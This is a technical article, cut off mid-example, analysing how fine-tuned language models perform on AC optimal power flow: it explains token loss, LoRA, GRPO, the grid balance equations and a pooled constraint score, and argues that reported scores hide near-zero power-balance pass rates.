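# Reasoning shortcuts in fine-tuned language models: well-formatted outputs that hide physically infeasible solutions

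## Fine-tuning and the optimal power flow problem

Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of choosing generator outputs and voltages that meet demand at the lowest cost within a grid's physical and operating limits. Grid operators solve it with numerical software, which can be slow on large grids, so researchers have trained neural networks to predict the software's answer directly. Some have tried large language models, which receive a text description of the grid and return the solution as text. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning several such models on solved problems made their answers better formatted and numerically closer to the reference, but the answers satisfied about as few of the physical constraints as before. The paper interprets this as a "reasoning shortcut", meaning that the models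 had learned what a solution looks like without learning to produce one.

### How a language model learns to write numbers

A language model reads and writes tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns every token a probability of coming next. The program running the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The model processes numbers in the same way. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026), the Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left. A generator output of 138.405 megawatts (MW) is therefore seven tokens for Qwen, counting the decimal point, and three for Llama.

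The length of number tokens affects how much a model must compute at each step. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that a model that writes one digit at a time needs to compute only the next digit, whereas a model with longer number tokens must compute several at once. Both write the leading digits first and cannot change them later.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a language model to reproduce reference answers token by token. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives the standard loss for one training example, here with $w$ for the model's weights:

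$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(w) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_w\left(y_t^{*} \mid x,\, y_{<t}^{*}\right)$$

The prompt is $x$, the reference answer has tokens $y_1^{*}, \dots, y_T^{*}$, and $\pi_w$ is the probability the model gives to each token, given the prompt and the reference tokens before it. Training lowers the loss by making the reference tokens more probable.

The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gives the reference token. Suppose the correct output is 97.112 MW and a digit-by-digit model gives the leading 9 a probability of 0.6. The loss at that position is $-\ln 0.6$, about 0.51. The loss is the same whether the other 0.4 sits on the digit 8 (an error of 10 MW) or the digit 1 (an error of 80 MW). Dutulescu and colleagues describe this as treating number tokens as unrelated classes. The total loss also gives a closing bracket the same weight as a leading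 digit, and it has no term for whether the numbers in an answer are consistent with each other. A model that reproduced every reference token exactly would satisfy the physical constraints as well as the reference does, but among inexact answers, the loss does not favor those that satisfy the constraints.

Retraining billions of weights takes a lot of computing power, so Bernier and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

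In-context learning puts solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *PowerGraph-LLM* (Bernier, Cao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same grid problem, placed 65 solved grids in the prompt before the one to be solved. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instructions and the problem.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a reinforcement-learning method. It needs a way to score answers and no reference answer to copy. For each prompt the model generates a group of answers, a program or a second model gives each a reward $r_i$, and the method computes an advantage

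$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one answer in four earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. The reward can be anything a program can compute, including a check of physical constraints.

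### The grid as a set of equations

In a grid model, buses are the nodes where equipment connects. Generators feed power in at some buses, loads draw it out, and lines and transformers carry it between buses. In an alternating-current (AC) grid, the voltage at each bus oscillates. A magnitude $V$ and an angle $\theta$ describe this voltage, and the angle gives the timing of the oscillation relative to a reference bus.

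Active power $P$, measured in megawatts, does the useful work. Reactive power $Q$, measured in megavars, moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment. It delivers no net energy, but it affects the voltages and also has to balance at every bus. Engineers usually express power and voltage in the per-unit system, relative to a chosen base value. On a 345-kilovolt bus, a voltage of 1.05 per unit is about 362 kilovolts, and with a power base of 100 megavolt-amperes, 138.405 MW is 1.384 per unit.

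The usual objective is the total cost of generation, which Jin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, write as a quadratic function of each generator's active power:

$$\min \sum_{g} \left(c_{2,g} P_g^2 + c_{1,g} P_g + c_{0,g}\right)$$

The optimal power flow problem would be easy if power could flow without loss or limit between any two points. If each generator also had a constant cost per megawatt-hour, an operator could rank the generators from cheapest to most expensive and use them in that order until output matched demand. Chatzivasileiadis (2018, *Optimization in Modern Power Systems*) calls this method economic dispatch and refers to the imaginary grid as a copperplate.

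On a real grid the voltages determine how power divides among the lines. The power that generators and loads inject at a bus must equal the power that the voltages drive from that bus into the network. For every bus $i$, with the terms slightly rearranged from *A New Perspective on Optimal Power Flow* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the balance of active power is

$$P_{G,i} - P_{D,i} = V_i \sum_{j} (B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij} + G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij})\, V_j$$

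and the balance of reactive power is

$$Q_{G,i} - Q_{D,i} = V_i \sum_{j} (G_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij} - B_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij})\, V_j$$

The subscripts $G$ and $D$ stand for generation and demand, and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle difference $\theta_i - \theta_j$. The coefficients $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ come from the electrical properties of the lines and are zero where no line joins the two buses. Each equation therefore involves only a bus and its direct neighbors. But every neighbor has its own pair of equations, so changing one voltage disturbs the balance at several buses.

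The operating limits are simpler:

$$P_g^{\min} \le P_g \le P_g^{\max}, \qquad Q_g^{\min} \le Q_g \le Q_g^{\max}, \qquad V_i^{\min} \le V_i \le V_i^{\max}, \qquad P_{ij}^2 + Q_{ij}^2 \le \left(S_{ij}^{\max}\right)^2$$

The last of these caps the flow on each line, because an overloaded line heats up and sags. *The QC Relaxation* (2015) gives a typical voltage band of 10% on either side of the nominal value.

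Among the constraints, or conditions a solution must meet, the only equalities are the power-balance equations and the convention that sets the reference angle to zero. All the limits are inequalities, which a model that predicts numbers approximately can still satisfy. If the correct voltage is 1.00 and the permitted band runs from 0.90 to 1.10, a prediction can miss by 0.05 in either direction and still pass. A balance equation allows no error beyond the tolerance set by the person checking it. The voltage and generator limits are also easier to check, because each applies to a single number that can be compared with a bound stated in the problem. Checking the balance at a bus requires combining the voltages of all its neighbors with the properties of the lines connecting them to the bus.

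### Why solvers iterate

Even the narrower task of finding the voltages when the generator settings are mostly known, which engineers call power flow, has no general formula for its answer. The unknown voltages multiply one another and sit inside sines and cosines. The standard method is Newton-Raphson. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the vector of unknowns and $\mathbf{F}(\mathbf{x})$ the mismatch in the balance equations, which should be zero. The solver starts from a guess and repeats the update

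$$\mathbf{x}^{(k+1)} = \mathbf{x}^{(k)} - \mathbf{J}^{-1}\,\mathbf{F}\left(\mathbf{x}^{(k)}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{J}$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $\mathbf{F}$. Each round measures how far the current guess is from balance and uses the slopes to estimate a correction. The solver stops when the mismatch falls below a set tolerance. As Dogoulis et al. (2025), in *KCLNet*, note, convergence is quadratic, which means that close to the solution each round roughly doubles the number of correct digits. From a poor starting guess the method can fail.

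OPF adds the cost and the limits. Interior-point methods, the standard choice, add to the cost a penalty that grows without bound as a variable approaches its limit. They take Newton steps on this modified problem and gradually shrink the penalty, so the solution can end up close to a limit where that is cheapest. The result satisfies the constraints to within a small tolerance, but it may not be the cheapest possible, because the problem is non-convex and can have several separate solutions, each the best in its own neighborhood. Xu and colleagues tested a five-bus grid with two such solutions, one 14% more expensive than the other. The interior-point solver they used for comparison found the more expensive one every time it converged.

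A language model that answers directly shows none of these steps. Its training examples contain the solver's final values but no intermediate guesses, and it writes those values once, from left to right. Bernier and colleagues doubt that a model could write out the iterations instead, because they expect rounding errors to compound from one round to the next. That probably overstates the problem, since Newton-Raphson recalculates the mismatch in every round and can correct an earlier error. But each mismatch must be calculated accurately, which even for a 9-bus grid requires arithmetic with a 9-by-9 matrix of complex numbers.

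### Intact and damaged grids

The solved problems come from *OPFData*, a collection that Lovett, Zgubič and colleagues (2024) built from ten standard test grids with 14 to 13,659 buses. For each problem, they multiplied every load by its own random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and solved the result with Ipopt, an interior-point solver. A solution lists the active and reactive power of every generator and the voltage magnitude and angle of every bus. This is 38 numbers for the 14-bus grid, which has 5 generators, and 344 for the 118-bus grid, which has 54.

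Each grid comes in two variants. In the N scenarios, all components are present and only the loads vary. In the N-1 scenarios, one component is missing. The name comes from a security rule that most power systems follow: a grid with N components must stay secure after losing any one of them. The dataset's N-1 problems are less demanding, since each requires only a solution for a grid that has already lost a particular component. Bernier and colleagues describe their N-1 cases as having one line disconnected. In the OPFData recipe, the missing component can also be a generator or transformer.

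Removing a line is a stricter test of a model trained on the intact grid than changing the loads. New loads change the left-hand side of the balance equations, whereas removing a line changes the coefficients $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ on the right, and therefore the relation between voltages and power that the model would need to have learned.

### Four properties of an answer

An answer can be parseable, numerically close to the reference, feasible or optimal, and these come apart more easily than one might expect.

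A parseable answer, or valid response, is one that a program can read in the required format. For the grid models, that format is JSON, a plain-text notation of labeled fields. Closeness to the solver's answer is usually measured by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the predicted numbers and the solver's. A feasible solution satisfies every constraint, and an optimal solution is a feasible one with the lowest cost.

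In a copperplate grid with a demand of 100 MW, generator A can produce up to 60 MW at €20 per megawatt-hour, and generator B up to 80 MW at €30. The cheapest dispatch runs A at its limit and takes the remaining 40 MW from B. The table compares this dispatch with two other answers, and all three are correctly formatted JSON. Errors are in per unit on a 100 MVA base.

| Output of A and B (MW) | Total (MW) | MSE against reference | Feasible | Cost per hour |
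|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 (reference) | 100 | 0 | yes | €2,400 |
| 59 and 39.5 | 98.5 | 0.0000625 | no | €2,365 |
| 50 and 50 | 100 | 0.01 | yes | €2,500 |

The answer of 59 and 39.5 is parseable and very close to the reference, and both generators are within their limits. But it leaves 1.5 MW of demand unmet. No grid could run in this state, because another source would have to supply the difference. The answer of 50 and 50 has 160 times the error, but it would work and would cost 4% more than the minimum.

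The infeasible answer is also the cheapest of the three because it generates less power than the customers use. In one of the tests by Xu and colleagues, the starting guess also cost less than the true optimum and violated the balance equations. A low cost is therefore little evidence that an answer is good until someone has checked that it is feasible.

A feasible answer does not have to resemble the reference. In the five-bus grid with two solutions, the generator at the first bus produces 181 MW in the cheaper solution and 246 MW in the more expensive one. If the dataset held the more expensive solution, a model that returned the cheaper one would have a large mean squared error even though its answer was feasible.

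## The power-grid experiment and what its constraint score measures

Bernier and colleagues first fine-tuned language models on optimal power flow in the 2025 study *PowerGraph-LLM*, and the results looked successful. They tested the open model Llama 3.1 8B on a 9-bus grid. Before fine-tuning, only 11.5% of its answers were valid, even with 65 solved examples in the prompt. The invalid answers typically explained how to solve the problem instead of solving it. After fine-tuning on 65,000 solved problems, 99.7% of its answers were valid, and the mean squared error of the generator outputs fell from 8.46 million to 0.0064. On a 30-bus grid, the share of valid answers rose from zero to 89.5%. The generator error of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell elevenfold, but its share of valid answers dropped from 97.7% to 93.1%.

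The earlier paper gave little evidence about whether the model's solutions satisfied physical constraints. It plotted the fine-tuned model's voltages beside the solver's and noted "only rare violations" at one bus, but did not check whether power balanced at any bus. In their March 2026 follow-up, Bernier and colleagues describe this as a gap in the earlier work, which had measured accuracy by mean squared error without verifying that the solutions satisfied the constraints.

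### The 2026 experiment

The follow-up used six open-weight models and the OPFData grids with 14, 30 and 118 buses. It applied supervised fine-tuning with LoRA to three ordinary instruction-following models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 32B. It applied GRPO, with a reward for satisfied constraints, to three reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer: QwQ 32B and two 8-billion-weight models distilled from DeepSeek R1. None of the six was among the strongest models available in March 2026, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

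Each experiment consisted of 1,000 conversations, each ending with a grid to solve. The experiments measured the share of valid responses, the mean squared error and a constraint-satisfaction score. The error is the sum of one term for generator power and one for bus voltages. The error and the score cover only answers that a program could parse.

The paper reports that supervised fine-tuning increased the share of valid answers and reduced the error for every model and grid, but the constraint score stayed at about 55–60%, its level before training. In the N-1 scenarios, the fine-tuned models gave fewer valid answers and made larger errors, while the score stayed at about the same level. Using a model four times the size did not change the score either.

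During fine-tuning, the model saw only a problem and its solution, with no other solved examples in the prompt. The main tests of the fine-tuned models did include solved examples, so the headline result comes from testing these models in a prompt format they had not been trained on.

### Where 55–60% comes from

The score pools three kinds of check. Each bus has one power-balance check and one voltage check, and each generator has one check of its active power. The balance check combines the active and reactive mismatch at bus $i$ into a single residual, which must not exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

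$$\sqrt{\Delta P_i^2 + \Delta Q_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta P_i$ and $\Delta Q_i$ are the differences between the power the answer injects at the bus (its predicted generation minus the demand) and the power its predicted voltages imply. The score is the number of passed checks divided by the number of checks, summed over all parsed answers $s$:

$$\text{CS} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_s \left(n^{(s)}_{\text{balance, passed}} + n^{(s)}_{\text{voltage, passed}} + n^{(s)}_{\text{generator, passed}}\right)}{\sum_s \left(n^{(s)}_{\text{balance}} + n^{(s)}_{\text{voltage}} + n^{(s)}_{\text{generator}}\right)}$$

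The score leaves out the limits on reactive power, line flow, and the angle difference between connected buses. *CANOS* (Piloto, Liguori and colleagues, 2024) includes the angle-difference limits in the full problem. An answer could pass every check in the score and still overload a line.

For an intact grid with $n$ buses and $m$ generators, the formula reduces to

$$\text{CS} = 100 \times \frac{n\,b + n\,v + m\,g}{2n + m}$$

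where $b$, $v$ and $g$ are the shares of balance, voltage and generator checks passed. If every limit check passes and every balance check fails, the score is $100(n+m)/(2n+m)$. Lovett and colleagues list 5, 6 and 54 generators for the three grids, and Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *PGLearn*, give the same counts. The 14-bus grid then scores 19/33, or 57.6%. The 30-bus grid scores 36/66, or 54.5%, and the 118-bus grid 172/290, or 59.3%.

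These three values span almost exactly the range of the plateau. Bernier and colleagues attribute the plateau to failed balance checks, which they put at roughly 40% of the total. Scores tend to be lower on 30 buses than on 14 because the 30-bus grid has fewer generators per bus, so easy checks make up less of its total.

The study's appendix lists pass rates for each type of check on the two smaller grids. Putting these rates into the formula reproduces all six scores reported for fine-tuned models with solved examples in the prompt. The "calculated" column in this table is not in the paper.

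| Grid | Model | Generator limits passed | Voltage limits passed | Power balance passed | Calculated score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 99.9% | 0.609% | 57.79 | 57.8 |
| 14 buses | Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 1.92% | 58.39 | 58.4 |
| 14 buses | Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 100% | 1.41% | 58.17 | 58.2 |
| 30 buses | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 98.8% | 2.35% | 55.07 | 55.1 |
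| 30 buses | Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 4.22% | 56.46 | 56.5 |
| 30 buses | Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 100% | 2.51% | 55.69 | 55.7 |

The models scored 58% by passing nearly all the limit checks but almost none of the balance checks, so the score does not mean that their answers were a little more than half right.

The limit checks are also very easy to pass. In the standard test case behind the 30-bus grid, voltages may range from 0.94 to 1.06 per unit, and every generator may produce zero active power. Four of the six generators must do so because they supply only reactive power. A model that ignored the problem and always returned an answer with every generator at zero, every voltage at 1.00 and every angle at zero would pass all 36 limit checks. It would also pass the balance check at four buses where there is no load and equal voltages drive no power in or out. That answer would pass 40 of 66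 checks, or 60.6%, while delivering no power. All three fine-tuned models in the table scored lower on this grid.

### What moved inside the plateau

On the 30-bus grid, each percentage point in the balance pass rate adds only 0.45 points to the score. If all the limit checks pass, a score between 55% and 60% can mean a balance pass rate anywhere from 1% to 12%. The pass rates in the appendix show changes that are hard to see in the score.

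| Grid | Model | Balance passed, untuned | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, N-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00% | 0.61% | 0.21% |
| 14 buses | Qwen3 8B | 2.77% | 1.92% | 0.61% |
| 14 buses | Qwen2.5 32B | 1.19% | 1.41% | 0.43% |
| 30 buses | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22% | 2.35% | 0.77% |
| 30 buses | Qwen3 8B | 0.24% | 4.22% | 2.98% |
| 30 buses | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.13% | 2.51% | 0.75% |

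On the 30-bus grid, fine-tuning multiplied the pass rate by between 11 and 19. Qwen3 8B went from balancing one bus in every 14 answers to about 1.3 buses per answer, still far short of the 30 a working grid needs. All three models improved on this grid, but two of the three got slightly worse on the 14-bus grid. The paper's summary that constraint satisfaction stayed "essentially unchanged" fairly describes the level, but it doesn't mention that fine-tuning had a consistent effect on power balance on the 30-bus grid and not on the 14-bus grid.

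In a pooled score, a loss on one constraint can also offset a gain on another. On 30 buses, Llama 3.1 8B improved its balance rate, but its voltage pass rate fell from 100% to 98.8%, which offset more than half of the gain in the pooled score. *ML-OPF-Bench* (2026), a comparison of machine-learning methods for the same problem, reports a similar trade-off on the 118-bus grid, where one method reduced a neural network's reactive-power violations but increased its voltage violations.

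The N-1 results are worse than the nearly unchanged pooled score suggests. In five of the six rows, removing a component cut the balance pass rate by about two-thirds. The pooled score changed by less than two points in every case because so few balance checks had passed before the removal. Some of that change may come from the number of checks rather than from the models. If the missing component is a generator, as the OPFData recipe allows, the 14-bus grid has 32 checks instead of 33, and a solution that fails every balance check but passes all the others scores 56.3% instead of 57.6%.

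The appendix has no breakdown for 118 buses, but the scores imply that the models were failing some of the easy limit checks too. After fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B scored 57.2% and Qwen2.5 32B scored 55.6%. Both scores are within the plateau but below the 59.3% that a model would get by passing every limit check and nothing else. On average, at least 6 of the 172 limit checks must have failed in each answer from Qwen3 8B, and nearly 11 in each answer from Qwen2.5 32B.

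The untuned reasoning models differ from one another more than their scores show. On 30 buses, the two DeepSeek models passed 10.6% and 11.7% of balance checks, while QwQ 32B passed 0.2%. The model that passed 11.7% also had by far the worst numerical accuracy, with a mean squared error that spiked above 10 on the smaller grids, so mean squared error was a poor guide to which model balanced more buses. A few very inaccurate answers can produce an error that large, so most of the model's answers may not have been bad.

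### Prompts without solved examples

Bernier and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models zero-shot, the format used in their training. The balance rates below are calculated from the reported scores, assuming that every limit check passed. If some failed, the true balance rates must be higher.

| Grid | Model | Score with examples | Score zero-shot | Implied balance passed, zero-shot | MSE with examples | MSE zero-shot |
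|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.8 | 63.8 | 14.7% | 0.0039 | 0.0053 |
| 14 buses | Qwen3 8B | 58.4 | 59.5 | 4.5% | 0.0035 | 0.0294 |
| 14 buses | Qwen2.5 32B | 58.2 | 64.7 | 16.8% | 0.0025 | 0.0054 |
| 30 buses | Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 61.9 | 16.2% | 0.0042 | 0.0260 |
| 30 buses | Qwen3 8B | 56.5 | 55.1 | 1.2% | 0.0014 | 0.0246 |
| 30 buses | Qwen2.5 32B | 55.7 | 59.8 | 11.6% | 0.0008 | 0.0101 |

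Removing the examples raised the constraint score in five of the six rows and raised the mean squared error in all six. For example, the error of Qwen2.5 32B on 30 buses was 12 times larger without examples, but the model passed more than four times as many balance checks. The authors discuss only the error and valid responses in this comparison, not the constraint scores. Three of the scores are above 60%, a level the authors say a GRPO-trained model reached for the first time.

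The study reports no zero-shot results for untuned models, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning or the change of prompt caused the higher balance rate. Supervised fine-tuning may have taught the models some physics, and the examples in the prompt may have interfered with it. A model given examples might copy their typical values, which would keep the error low while largely ignoring the loads in the actual problem.

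The passes may also have come from easy buses. On the 30-bus grid, 16.2% is just under five buses per answer, and the constant answer described above balances four. The published results are not broken down by bus, so they don't show whether the models balanced buses with real loads or only those with almost no power to balance.

### The prompt test, and a problem with the formatting result

To test whether the prompt was holding the models back, the researchers asked ChatGPT to write a better one, with more physical context, clearer formatting instructions and more emphasis on the constraints. The paper concludes that the new prompt had "virtually no impact", which is accurate for three of the four combinations tested, where the score changed by less than a point. But for Qwen3 8B on 30 buses, the score rose from 54.7 to 60.4 and the valid share from 91.2% to 98.5%. Assuming every limit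 check passed, the share of balance checks passed rose from 0.2% to about 13%, a larger gain than the same model made from fine-tuning when tested with examples. Unless the figure is a misprint, the paper's conclusion is too strong.

The paper does not state whether the models in this comparison were fine-tuned, but their scores show that they were not. With the original prompt, the scores are 58.0 and 58.8 on 14 buses and 54.6 and 54.7 on 30 buses. The formula gives exactly these values for the untuned models and different values for the fine-tuned ones. The table therefore appears to give the valid shares and errors before fine-tuning, which the paper otherwise shows only in charts.

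Those numbers do not fit the statement that fine-tuning improved formatting for every model and grid. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gave valid answers to 100% of the problems on both grids. Afterward, with examples in the prompt, its rate was 95.0% on 14 buses and 47.1% on 30. Qwen3 8B fell from 99.8% to 99.3% on 14 buses and rose from 91.2% to 97.5% on 30. The mean squared error fell by between 2% and 19% in three of the four comparisons, but rose from 0.0017 to 0.0042 for Llama on 30 buses.

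Fine-tuning clearly improved Qwen3 8B's formatting on the 118-bus grid, raising its rate of valid answers from zero to 38.3%, but Llama 3.1 8B stayed at zero. The *PowerGraph-LLM* results show a much larger gain, from a much lower starting point. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model the format, but in the 2026 experiment the smaller models already followed it on the smaller grids before tuning. The contrast between improved formatting and unimproved physics is less clear in that experiment than the paper's summary suggests, though the low balance rates do not depend on that contrast.

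### Pooled scores and all-or-nothing feasibility

The natural measure of feasibility is the share of answers that pass all their checks. *TravelPlanner* (2024), a test of how well language models plan trips, reports two pass rates. The "micro" rate is the share of individual constraints satisfied, pooled over all plans, and the "macro" rate is the share of plans that satisfy all their constraints. The constraint score in the power-grid study is a micro rate. *ConstraintBench* (2026) uses a stricter measure than either rate, counting only answers that are feasible and within 0.1% of the solver's optimum.

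The pooled score can be much higher than the share of answers that pass every check. If each check passed independently with a probability of 99%, the pooled score would be 99% on any grid, but the chance of passing every check would be 72% on the 14-bus grid, 52% on the 30-bus grid and 5% on the 118-bus grid. The checks in a real grid are not independent, since neighboring buses share voltages, but an answer for a larger grid still has more checks it can fail.

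Bernier and colleagues do not report the share of answers that are fully feasible, but the results in their appendix imply an upper bound. A fully feasible answer balances every bus, so the share of such answers cannot exceed the share of balance checks passed. For the fine-tuned models with examples in the prompt, this bound is 4.2% on the 30-bus grid and 1.9% on the 14-bus grid. The true share is probably zero or close to it, because reaching the bound would require a few fully feasible answers and no balanced bus in any of the others.

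A side experiment on calibration supports the same conclusion. The authors measured how well the confidence of Llama 3.1 8B matched its success at satisfying constraints on the 14-bus grid. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and actual success, was 0.696 before fine-tuning and 0.720 after it. The fine-tuned model's error on the N-1 problems was 0.677. The authors conclude that the model was badly calibrated and that fine-tuning did not help.

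The study does not explain how it obtained confidence or what counted as success, but its figures match those of a model that always has the same confidence $c$ in an event that never happens. Such a model's calibration error is $c$, its Brier score (the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome) is $c^2$, and its negative log-likelihood is $-\ln(1-c)$. With $c = 0.696$, the last two come to 0.484 and 1.191, and the study reports 0.485 and 1.192. The figures after fine-tuning match just as closely. If success meant satisfying every constraint, the model was about 70% confident each time and wrong every time. This is an inference from three rows of numbers, and the study may have defined success differently.

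When every answer fails, an all-or-nothing rate is zero both for a model that balances 29 of 30 buses and for one that balances none. Liu, Stiasny and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, therefore report a graded score as well. They tested eight neural networks, none of them a language model, on the easier power-flow task for the 14-bus grid. When both the grid layout and the load pattern differed from training, no network produced any answers that were feasible by their main "practical" standard, but a graded score can still rank the networks.

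Klamkin and colleagues recommend reporting, for each type of constraint, the proportion violated and the size of the violations. The appendix of the power-grid study gives the proportions for each type but not the sizes. Piloto and colleagues show why the separation matters. The last layer of their network forces every voltage and generator output to stay within its limits, so those checks pass automatically, and they report violations only for the constraints their design does not guarantee. Under the pooled score, even an untrained copy of their network would get at least 57.6% on the 14-bus grid.

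### Answers that a program could not read

Leaving unparseable answers out of the score can make a model look better than it is. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1% on 30 buses with examples in the prompt, slightly more than the 54.6% it appears to have scored before. But the new score covers only the 47.1% of its answers that could be parsed. If an unparseable answer counts as failing all 66 checks, the fine-tuned model's score falls to 26.0%, less than half the untuned model's score, which stays at 54.6%.

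Counting invalid answers as zeros also changes how the prompts compare. On 14 buses, Qwen3 8B scored slightly higher zero-shot than with examples (59.5% against 58.4%), but only 32.8% of its zero-shot answers were valid. With the invalid answers counted, it scores 19.5% zero-shot and 58.0% with examples. For Llama on 30 buses, the zero-shot advantage instead grows, to 51.1% against 26.0%. On 118 buses, none of the three fine-tuned models gave a valid zero-shot answer, so the study reports no scores there, whereas counting the failures would give each of them a zero.

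There is some reason to report whether an answer parses separately from whether it meets the constraints. A grid operator could ask the model again after an unreadable answer, and researchers studying physical reasoning may not want to penalize a missing bracket. But the problems with parsed answers are not a random sample. A model may be more likely to finish its JSON correctly on a problem that resembles its training data, and then the constraint score covers the easier cases. *TravelPlanner*'s final pass rate avoids this by dividing the number of fully successful plans by the total number tested.

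### The missing tolerance

Whether a bus passes its balance check depends on the tolerance $\varepsilon$, and Bernier and colleagues never give its value. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning Acceleration for Large-Scale AC-OPF with Topology Changes* (2026), which also reports the share of buses, generators and lines that satisfy each constraint, uses a tolerance of $10^{-2}$. If that is in per unit on a base of 100 megavolt-amperes, it allows a mismatch of up to 1 MW at each bus.

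The choice of standard can determine whether most answers pass. Liu and colleagues judged the same answers by several standards. Their practical standard is already generous, since it allows the typical mismatch at a load bus to reach twice the typical load. When they trained the networks on one grid layout and tested them on 50, 10% to 22% of the answers met this standard. Their relaxed standard allows a mismatch of eight times the typical load, and 56% to 87% of the same answers met it.

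A pass rate near zero is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the tolerance or the size of the residuals. The network that Piloto and colleagues trained left average mismatches of roughly 0.002 to 0.025 per unit at each bus, which they consider acceptable for some planning work. With a tolerance of 0.0001, most of those buses would probably fail. The language models in the power-grid study may have missed by similar amounts or by amounts as large as the loads, and either would produce the same score of about 55–60%.

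## Why a small numerical error can still break the physics

The fine-tuned models failed nearly all their power-balance checks on the 14- and 30-bus grids, even though their mean squared errors on those grids were only 0.0008 to 0.0042 when the prompt included solved examples. The token loss and the mean squared error both measure agreement with the solver's answer, and only the power-balance residual measures whether an answer's own power and voltages are consistent with each other.

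### From token loss to numerical error

The token loss ignores both a digit's place in the number and its distance from the correct digit. Suppose the reference output is 97.112 MW and the model writes one digit per token. An answer of 17.112 MW is off by 80 MW and an answer of 97.113 MW is off by 0.001 MW, but each has one wrong token. Two numbers can also be almost equal and have no digits in common, such as 99.999 and 100.000.

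Several groups have tried to build numerical distance into the loss. Number Token Loss, a method from 2025, adds a penalty for probability on distant digits. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha \sum_t \sum_{d=0}^{9} \hat{p}_t(d)\,\left|d - d_t^{*}\right|$$

where $d_t^{*}$ is the correct digit at position $t$, $\hat{p}_t(d)$ is the probability of digit $d$ among the ten digits, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the correct digit is 9 and the model puts a probability of 0.4 on 8, the inner sum is 0.4. If it puts the 0.4 on 1 instead, the sum is 3.2. Another variant, which *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes, squares the gap between the correct digit and the average predicted digit. That version can be zero for a bad prediction. When the correct digit is 4, a model that splits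 its probability evenly between 3 and 5 pays no penalty and never writes a 4.

The first version still ignores the position of the digit, so an error of one gets the same penalty in the tens place, where it means 10 MW, as in the thousandths place. Zheng and colleagues therefore weight the digits by place, but with their default settings the tens digit counts only 3.2 times as much as the thousandths digit, although it is worth 10,000 times as much. *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models* (Fei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty on the whole number. In *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026), each training step of a small Qwen model took almost three times as long with this penalty as with the ordinary loss.

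Losses that account for the distance between numbers have so far brought modest gains. Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on short arithmetic expressions. The ordinary loss gave 70.0% exact answers and a mean absolute error of 1.28. Number Token Loss and the whole-number loss both did worse, with about 67–68% exact answers and an error of 1.66. Zuo and colleagues' own loss, which treats nearby numbers as similar, gave 72.0% exact answers and an error of 1.16. Zheng and colleagues found that adding a distance penalty to their own loss lowered average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 55.1% to 54.3%. They caution that losses of this kind help a model write a number accurately but do not teach it to add or multiply. Checking a power balance requires many additions and multiplications.

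Training with the ordinary loss can still produce accurate numbers. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) concludes that this loss is a valid way to train a model that predicts numbers digit by digit. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) tested LLaMA on continuing number sequences, and the model's predictions explained 99.58% of the variance in the correct values. That score may be high partly because the test was easy. In the paper's example, every number lies between 400 and 450, and any guess in that range would score well if the other sequences covered different ranges.

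The power-grid models also came close to the solver's numbers when trained with only the ordinary loss. A number-aware loss might bring them closer still, but it would compare each number with its reference separately and would not measure whether the numbers are consistent with each other.

### A grid with two buses

Take a generator at bus 1 that supplies a 100 MW load at bus 2 through a single line. The line has no resistance and a reactance $X$ of 0.05 per unit on a 100 MVA base. Both voltage magnitudes are 1.00. The balance equation for active power then reduces to

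$$P_{12} = \frac{V_1 V_2}{X}\sin\theta_{12}$$

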